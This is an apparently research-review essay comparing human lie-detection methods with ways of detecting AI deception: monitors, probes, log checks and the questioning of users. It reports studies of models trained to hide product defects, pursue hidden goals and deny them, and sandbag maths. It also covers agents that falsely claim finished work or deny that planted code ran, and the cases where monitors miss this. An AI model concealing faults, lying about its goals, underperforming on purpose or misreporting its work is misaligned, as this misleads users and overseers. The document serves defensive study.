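Take the assistant's claim that the heater has no faults. If the model is 60% likely to make it whatever the reasoning contains, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0, because the reasoning provides no information about the answer. If the claim has an 80% chance after its own reasoning but chances of 20%, 10% and 10% after three other pieces, the average is 30%. The ratio is then about 2.7 and its logarithm about 1, before the division by length. (These numbers are invented.)

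The training focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how far the model can change which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which makes ordinary words less likely to take on a private meaning. The method does not need labelled examples of deception or a monitor's verdicts.

One of their tests resembled the heater example. They started with a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Earlier training had taught this version to conceal product defects and to keep its strategy out of its reasoning. They tested it on 200 new scenarios before and after 700 steps of the new training, and counted an answer as deceptive if it denied a defect described in the prompt. The prompt's description is good evidence that the model took the defect to be real.

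| | Before training | After training | After a reward for longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied the defect | 55.6% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| Refused to answer | 27.1% | 0.8% | 67.1% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |
| Average length of reasoning, in tokens | 124 | 122 | 374 |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The new training more than halved the denials and made the remaining ones much easier to catch. Longer reasoning can't explain this. As the last column shows, a model that Anwar and colleagues rewarded simply for writing more produced three times as much reasoning, but the monitor still caught fewer than four in ten of its denials.

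On scenarios that yielded deception both before and after training, the share of deception caught rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, nearly the same improvement as overall. This comparison matters because the trained model lied less often, so its remaining denials might have come from scenarios that were already easier to monitor.

The method did less well on a smaller model that had learned to pass visible programming tests with code that failed hidden ones. The hidden tests showed that the code was wrong, which is weaker evidence about what the model believed. The monitor caught 1.4% of these shortcuts before the new training and 37.4% after it, so it still missed most of them, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. In both experiments, the researchers started with models that had been deliberately made hard to monitor, so the gains on ordinary models may be smaller.

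### Judging an answer without its reasoning

A monitor that has only a model's answer must judge from that text whether something is wrong. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested this with "hidden intentions", covert agendas in a model's answers that can influence what users believe or do. The paper defines ten kinds. For example, a cooking assistant may recommend a brand of appliance without disclosing that the brand paid for it, or a model may invent a consensus ("most people think") to discourage disagreement.

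Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, produced the answers in a setup that added a hidden intention whenever a request touched on a chosen topic. Half of the 400 requests for each kind triggered the intention. Language models then judged each answer together with its request. They either received a description of the intention to look for or had to decide whether the answer contained any hidden intention.

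| Judge | Missed, with a description | False alarms, with a description | Missed, without one | False alarms, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the hidden intentions, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the harmless answers. Giving the judges all ten descriptions at once helped only partly. GPT-5.4, the newest judge, was no better overall than GPT-4.1. This comparison gives little reason to expect a model to do better just because it is newer, though today's strongest models might.

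Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because an answer could contain a hidden intention other than the one the researchers had planted. This can't explain the missed cases. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one judge, Qwen's QwQ-32B, and found that it often reasoned its way to the conclusion that a manipulative answer was harmless. Language models that judge whether people are lying have a similar bias towards rating statements as truthful.

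The test was easier than real monitoring because the planted intentions were overt and half of the answers contained one. If only one answer in 100 contained one, about one in 25 of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct, assuming the same error rates it had without a description.

The labels record whether the setup planted an intention, and human annotators confirmed a sample of them, but the experiment doesn't establish what any model believed. Some of the ten kinds, such as suggesting insecure code or refusing reasonable questions, don't require a false statement or even a purpose of the model's own. The results are therefore about recognising covert influence, only some of which is lying.

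### Detail, hedging and self-reference

Judges like these respond to a text as a whole. A direct test of the human cues would score honest and deceptive answers separately for detail, hedging and self-reference, with the same topics and similar lengths in both groups. The experiments described here measured overall detection, so they don't show directly whether models' lies contain less detail or fewer uses of "I" than their true statements, though they offer some indirect evidence.

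Hedging is unlikely to be a consistent sign of hidden intent, because a model with hidden intent may hedge either more or less than it should. Srivastav and colleagues' ten kinds of hidden intention include strategic vagueness, in which a model avoids a clear answer with phrases like "it depends" and "some experts believe", and a false air of authority, in which it sounds more certain than it should. A detector that treated hedging as suspicious would tend to catch vague answers and miss overconfident ones, and treating confidence as suspicious would reverse those errors. Hedging can also be honest, when a model is unsure.

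Style in general did not reliably reveal hidden intentions either. Srivastav and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings of the answers, then tested them on answers with the same kinds of hidden intention but a different topic. For several kinds, the F1 score fell below 0.15. The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. They had learned the topic that went with the manipulation, much as the hotel-review classifier had learned to rely on the word "Chicago".

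Deception games could provide better material, because the rules give a player a reason to lie and a record of the game shows what each player knew. Hollinsworth and colleagues include text from such games in Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a collection of 163,016 conversations, exactly half of them honest and half deceptive. They controlled the whole collection for length and number of messages, so a detector could not succeed by noticing that lies are shorter. But they used FIBS to train detectors that read a model's internal activity, and did not analyze individual verbal cues in the conversations.

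No verbal cue could have worked in one of their tests, where two models both denied having a particular hidden goal and only one denial was true. A monitor that reads only text can't distinguish two models that use the same words, just as a guardrail can't distinguish an investigator from a fraudster when both send the same request. But the two models may still differ internally.

### How probes work

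Researchers train a simple probe in much the same way as the hotel-review classifier, but with a model's internal activity instead of word counts. They run the model on conversations in which they know whether its last statement is honest or deceptive, and record its activity at a chosen point as a list of thousands of numbers. Logistic regression then gives each number a weight. The probe can pick up the same kinds of confound as the classifier, so it also needs to be tested on a different kind of conversation.

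Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tested probes on six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes did no better than guessing at telling the two apart on the smallest models, but reached 70% to 80% accuracy on larger ones and over 90% on a larger model trained to reason.

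This design resembles DEFABEL's, in which people argued against their own beliefs, but nobody checked what the models believed. The researchers treated the official answer as true and asked the models to argue against it. They themselves doubt whether an argument written on request counts as true deception. A probe might also succeed by detecting that the argument supports a wrong answer, even if the model doesn't know it's wrong.

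Hollinsworth and colleagues made probes more general by training them on FIBS, which combines 28 kinds of material, and by letting the larger probes read activity from many words and several layers of the network. They also used a method that resembles an interview. After the model's statement, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and supplied the answer "Yes", then did the same with "No". Subtracting one of the probe's two scores from the other removes much of the effect of features specific to the conversation.

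The labels in FIBS required only that the conversation contained a fact and that the model's statement contradicted it. A check by another model suggested that fewer than 1% of the labels were wrong. The material is mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the conversations include any reasoning.

### Probes and text monitors

Hollinsworth and colleagues then compared probes with text monitors on AI agents doing a harmless task with software tools. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden task the user had not requested. These instructions and the record of the agent's actions establish what it knew, so if it then denied doing anything the user hadn't asked for, the denial was a lie.

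On 700 runs from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, and the strongest text monitor had 97.7%. On a larger benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. These differences are small, but they grow when false alarms must be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a strong open model. Probes also need far less compute, because they use activity the agent already produces.

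But the text monitors in this comparison saw only the agent's actions, not its reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the reasoning because they expect it to become less useful for monitoring in future models. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a probe beats a monitor that can read the agent's reasoning. Even a false-positive rate of 1% per step may be too high for long tasks. If errors were independent, an honest agent that took 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

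### What the model believed

The harder tests involved lies that nobody could recognise from the conversation alone, so Hollinsworth and colleagues needed other evidence of what the model took to be true.

In one test, the researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times without any pressure, and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then added a hint, an answer key that pointed to a different answer, and collected both replies that followed it and replies that didn't. Following the hint isn't necessarily dishonest, because an answer key is a good reason to change one's mind. The researchers therefore also asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. If the model had switched answers, "yes" is false even if the key had persuaded it. The best probes were almost always right, except on the smallest models.

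Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. The AUC was at least 98% for every model except the smallest. This test provides weaker evidence of what the models believed, because the labels came from another model that judged whether the answers were true. A model that had learned a false version of events would give false answers without lying.

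The last test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One makes up citations when someone asks about AI safety. Another steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs when they ask about renting computer chips. The researchers knew each goal because they or others had trained the model to pursue it. They used a reasoning monitor to select the examples, keeping the lies it flagged and the honest denials it didn't flag. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out any lie that the model's reasoning did not reveal.

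The probe's AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight versions, and 81% and 83% for two others. The researchers also tried a much simpler method. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities of answering yes and no. This did about as well overall, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

The Bird Labs model pursues its goal only when it's told that the customer is a business. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the model talked to customers on the free plan, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in those conversations the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, those denials aren't lies and the probe shouldn't flag them, but someone who relied on it to inspect the model before release could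 miss the goal by testing only free-plan conversations.

The eighth version had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose, and the probe barely distinguished its false denials from honest ones (AUC 63%). Further tests suggested that this model did not necessarily believe it had the goal, despite its training. When the researchers put an example of its poor performance into the conversation, the AUC rose to 93%. The earlier denials may therefore have been mislabelled as lies rather than misjudged by the probe.

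## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Research on human lies would help with AI systems if disguised requests and deceptive reasoning resembled lies in the ways that make lies detectable. For a verbal cue to carry over, five premises have to hold:

1. The author, whether a person or a model, asserts something.
2. The author produces the deceptive version differently from the honest one, for example by inventing an event instead of remembering it.
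3. That difference affects the words.
4. The author can't easily remove its traces.
5. The traces are much the same in different settings.

Psychologists developed most of their lie-detection methods for accounts of past events, such as alibis, and some of the methods' premises are only partly true even for those accounts.

| Premise | False alibi | Hidden plan | Disguised request | Deceptive reasoning |
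|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author asserts something | Yes | Yes, once someone asks | Sometimes | Usually in the answer; the reasoning may contain no lie |
| Deceptive and honest versions arise differently | Usually | Partly, since both describe an imagined future | Doubtful | Unclear |
| The difference affects the words | Weakly | Weakly, and mainly under unexpected questions | Not shown | Sometimes, when the reasoning states the plan |
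| The author can't easily remove the traces | Partly true | Partly true | False | False if training rewards their removal |
| The traces are stable | Partly true | Mostly false | Not shown | Mixed results for the detectors tested |

The verdicts on alibis and hidden plans come from experiments. The verdicts in the other two columns rely more on judgment, because researchers have rarely looked for the cues of human lying in requests or model text.

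### Requests without a false statement

Intelligence officers face a similar problem when they ask a source whether he has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person and he says no. *'Language of lies'* (Nahari, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2019) includes this among the urgent unsolved problems of lie detection. Liars and honest people give the same one-word answer, so there is no account to score for verbal cues. The officer also doesn't know when or where a leak might have happened, which makes it hard to choose the next question. A bare request to an AI system provides even less to analyse, since it doesn't contain a denial.

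Hiding a purpose can affect how people describe their actions, even when the description is true. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, describe an experiment in which everyone went on the same mission, but the liars had to hide the reason for it. The interviewer asked only what they had done, which the liars could answer truthfully, but they gave fewer details than the truth tellers. In another experiment, liars left out one part of a mission and also said less about the rest. Liars seem to prefer simple stories even when they don't have to invent anything.

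This is the best evidence from human research that a disguised request might be recognisable even if everything in it is true. But someone asking an AI system for help has a reason to include detail, because the system needs it to give a useful answer. Honest users also write many very short requests, so a lack of detail would be weak evidence of harmful intent.

Information manipulation theory, which Velutharambath and colleagues review, fits Marcus's requests better than ideas about memory or fear do. It describes deception as a breach of the expectation that people in conversation will give enough information and that it will be true, relevant and clear. The short, friendly reply Marcus wanted gave the investor too little information, though his instruction alone didn't reveal this.

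### No memory to draw on

CBCA and Reality Monitoring assume that an honest account comes from memory of an experience. A shop's AI assistant has never seen or touched the heater a customer asks about. Whether its answer is true or false, it relies on its product notes and training, so there is no reason to expect a true answer to contain more sensory detail than a false one.

An AI agent that has just finished a task is a closer match to a witness, because the text it works from includes a record of its actions. But both honest and false reports can draw on that record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Such an agent could describe its tests in accurate detail and still be wrong about whether it had finished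 the job.

Memory only partly explains these cues, even in people. Nahari and colleagues note that the research behind Reality Monitoring didn't involve anyone trying to deceive. Liars also choose what to leave out, and a model might do the same. For example, a model planning to mislead a customer might keep its answer short to avoid contradicting itself. Psychologists' cues would then have a basis in strategy instead of memory, but this is conjecture.

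Models may not always produce deceptive answers differently from honest ones. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of a dog that whines at the door, then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. The owner thought the dog needed the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door, without any intent to deceive.

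They raise the same doubt about a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been trying to fool the monitor or may just have picked up a habit of writing that way. If it was a habit, there was no hidden plan or suppressed truth to leave traces in the summaries.

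### Effort and fear

If lying takes people more effort, a model might reason for longer when it lies. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, using three models and 210 multiple-choice questions. They told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care what is true. Gemma used 10% fewer reasoning tokens as a truth-teller than as a liar, GPT-OSS used 51% fewer, and Qwen used 68% fewer.

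But all three models reasoned more as bullshitters than as truth-tellers, and about as much as they did as liars or more. This contradicts another prediction of the same theory, that bullshitting should take the least reasoning because a bullshitter doesn't have to work out the truth or suppress it. Some of the extra text was about how to play the role, or whether the instruction was a test of the model's safety training. Liars also had three wrong answers to choose from, while only one answer was right. The results fit two explanations about equally well: that lying takes more thought, and that odd instructions do. Giving the models an equally odd but honest role would help separate the two.

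A token count could still be useful, because some companies reveal the count while keeping the reasoning private. But the differences in token count are between averages, and Morales and colleagues don't claim that the count can detect an individual lie. The count also isn't a cue in the model's answer, which in this experiment was a single letter.

There is even less reason to look for signs of fear. A model doesn't face prison, and nobody has shown that model text contains an equivalent of a witness's nervousness. A user typing at home may not be very frightened either, since the most likely consequence of failure is a refusal.

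### Editing and trying again

A suspect can't take back an answer in a police interview, but a user can rewrite a request until it works. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of the versions that a user writes, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

Real attempts aren't independent. The user learns from each refusal, which helps him, but a company that can link the attempts to one account may notice the series of refusals.

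He can also ask a language model to do the rewriting. When Pfründer and colleagues had a model reword lies to fool a classifier, almost all the cues in the new wording were signs of truthfulness. Honest people also use models to improve their writing, so polished wording isn't suspicious in itself.

Even a cue that overcame these problems would need a cutoff. Nahari and colleagues examined studies of two interview techniques that rely on counting details. Avoiding any false accusations would have meant missing about 60% of the liars on average. Scores also varied so much between studies that any single cutoff would have misjudged every truth teller in one study or every liar in another. A company that set one cutoff for all its users would face at least as much variation.

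Detectors of model lies can have a similar weakness. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that basic detection methods often fail when researchers apply them to a different type of lie, particularly if the conversation itself doesn't reveal the lie.

### What can carry over

Models learned to write from human text, so they may have learned how liars write. Some of the reasoning in Morales and colleagues' experiment supports this argument. Qwen, for example, reasoned that a liar should usually pick the wrong answer that sounds most plausible. But human text is also full of mistaken beliefs about liars, such as that they stumble over their stories, and a model may have learned those instead. Even a model that imitated real liars perfectly would reproduce only cues that are weak in people.

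Written reasoning is better evidence because models sometimes state a plan outright, which suspects seldom do in front of the police. When a model does, a monitor can detect the plan without relying on verbal cues of lying.

Checking a claim against evidence also does not depend on most of the five premises. It requires only an assertion and a relevant independent fact, so it can work on both models and people. Brennen and Magnussen conclude in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (2022) that the best general advice is to look for contradictions with other evidence or with the person's earlier statements. Vrij and colleagues observe that interview methods seem to work better the more independent evidence they use, though experimenters build such evidence into studies of strategic questioning.

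Many disguised requests allow this kind of check, because users often explain why they are asking. A user may claim to be a nurse, a locksmith or a researcher, and that claim could be false.

### Questioning a user

Suppose a hospital has an AI system that supports its technicians. A user says she is the technician on duty and asks how to open a locked medicine cabinet without the code. The system has access to the repair orders, and one of them records that a nurse called Tom reported a jammed drawer in cabinet 4 at ten past two. It could proceed like this:

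1. It asks her to describe the job, without mentioning the repair order.
2. It asks which cabinet is faulty, who reported it and when, and tells her that it will check her answers against hospital records.
3. It compares her answers with the order.
4. If something doesn't match, it reveals what it knows a little at a time and asks her to explain.

The idea of telling her about the check comes from the verifiability approach. Vrij and colleagues report that the approach's average effect in human experiments rises to 0.80, nearly double the overall figure, when interviewers ask for checkable details. Revealing the evidence gradually is a technique from strategic use of evidence. The system might first mention a record of a fault on that floor, and only later say that it concerns cabinet 4. A liar may keep changing her story to fit each new fact.

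Priya really is the technician. She names cabinet 4 and Tom, but says he called at about three. Brennen and Magnussen stress that innocent people also contradict the evidence, so the system should ask her about the time before deciding. She explains that she didn't see the message until three, and the system gives her the instructions.

Daniel wants to steal the medicine. He has seen the repair order on a desk, so he gets every detail right and passes more easily than Priya. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* identifies rehearsal as a likely way to beat interviews that try to make lying harder. An unexpected question, such as what was wrong with the cabinet when he last serviced it, might still catch him if the hospital's records contain the answer. But such a question tests only whether someone is a technician, so a real technician who planned to steal the medicine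 would pass.

Elena is an honest technician who doesn't want to give a colleague's name to software. She offers few checkable details, which is a sign of lying under the verifiability approach. But she hasn't contradicted any record, so the system should offer her another way to confirm her role, such as a call to her supervisor. Thieves are rare, so if the system treated reticence as guilt, most of the people it turned away would be honest. Police can make a more serious version of this mistake. Nahari and colleagues point out that victims of violent crime often give disordered accounts with gaps, which can look like signs of lying.

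Brennen and Magnussen consider strategic use of evidence unsuitable for screening crowds because it takes so much skilled work. An AI system could question every user with little human work, but it would still need facts that an impostor doesn't know. A hospital has such facts in its records, but a public chatbot usually has only public information, which an impostor can look up.

There is little direct evidence on how well this would work. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) examines a related situation, in which an honest user makes a request that sounds harmful and then clarifies it. It tests whether the model's answer helps with the harmless purpose without enabling the harmful one. That is relevant to Priya's case, but it doesn't measure how many people like Daniel would get through. To find out, researchers could pay some participants to pose as technicians, much as psychologists have students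 commit mock thefts.

Simply telling a model to ask questions may not help much. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes instructions to ask one clarifying question when a request is ambiguous in a way that affects safety. Its main finding is that system prompts change how readily models refuse more than how well models separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Questions should help more if the system has something to compare the answers with.

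### Asking a model again

Nahari and colleagues recommend comparing people with themselves where possible, because this removes some of the variation between individuals. This comparison can be much cleaner with a model. A person remembers the previous interview, but researchers can return a model to exactly the same point in a conversation and ask again, or change one detail and see whether the answer changes.

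*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) illustrates this with a question about which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. The answer is Intel. The researchers ask the question several times, both on its own and with a remark that the user has always been loyal to AMD, Intel's rival. The pattern of answers suggests what is going on:

| Question alone | Question with the remark | Likely explanation |
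|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | Always wrong | The model has the fact wrong |
| Sometimes right | Sometimes right | The model is guessing |
| Right | Wrong | The model may be deceiving the user |

They also ask each question in a logically reversed form, to cancel out any general preference for one kind of answer.

The last pattern doesn't prove that the model meant to mislead. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, in which case both answers would be honest. The wrong answer might also be a habit, like the dog's whining. They suggest checking with closely related prompts. In the heater example, researchers could tell the assistant that the customer has already read about the faulty switch. If the assistant then stops denying the fault, it was probably responding to what the customer believed. If it still denies the fault, a habit is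 more likely.

A shop that wants accurate answers may not need to settle whether a model intends to deceive. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts an answer as deceptive if it contradicts information available to the model and would help the model carry out its instructions if a trusting reader acted on it. This definition doesn't require any claim about the model's intent.

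Repeated questioning cannot distinguish a model that tells the same lie every time from one that has the fact wrong.

### Comparing reports with logs

An AI agent's log can list every command it ran and every file it opened, which is far more than police usually know about what a suspect did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used logs to check what twelve models reported after reviewing sets of files. The agent skipped at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and its report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete reviews. Most of the misleading reports claimed that the agent had read every file, and the rest didn't mention the skipped files.

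Nobody had told the agents to lie or given them anything to hide. Smyth and colleagues didn't need to judge intent, because they only compared the work an agent reported with the work it had done. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

Some of an agent's errors may be visible only in its log. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk and inserted errors into correct runs, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of error left the reply to the customer unchanged. A model that read only the request and the reply flagged these faulty runs exactly as often as the matching correct ones. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all of these errors and none of the 100 correct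 runs. However, it usually missed invented promises in the reply, so a monitor needs to check both what the agent did and what it told the customer.

A monitor can also misread the log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that models acting as judges took a long series of actions as evidence of success, even when none of the actions had changed anything. On one benchmark, they did worse than chance at distinguishing false claims of success from honest reports of failure, with AUCs between 0.18 and 0.30.

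The judges in that test included older models such as GPT-4o, and clearer instructions may help newer ones. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions. When they gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs and asked it only to find such claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. With guidance on common errors, such as presenting a partly finished task as complete, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same team developed the guidance and labelled the reports, so the improvement might be smaller if someone else had labelled them.

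*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) adds the agent's plan to the comparison. It translates the plan, the log and the report into the same six types of action, which makes it easier to see where they differ.

The log has to be kept where the agent cannot alter or delete it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file could take the place of a software module and run unwanted code. The code ran in 62 trials. The agents showed some awareness of the risk in 74% of these, but only 21% of the final reports mentioned the security problem, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. Agents also sometimes deleted or overwrote the file the code had left. The researchers could reconstruct what had happened because they had kept a separate history of the file system.

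Even a secure log shows only what an agent did, so it can't confirm the agent's explanation of why it acted. Many of the false claims that Yang and colleagues found may have been honest mistakes.
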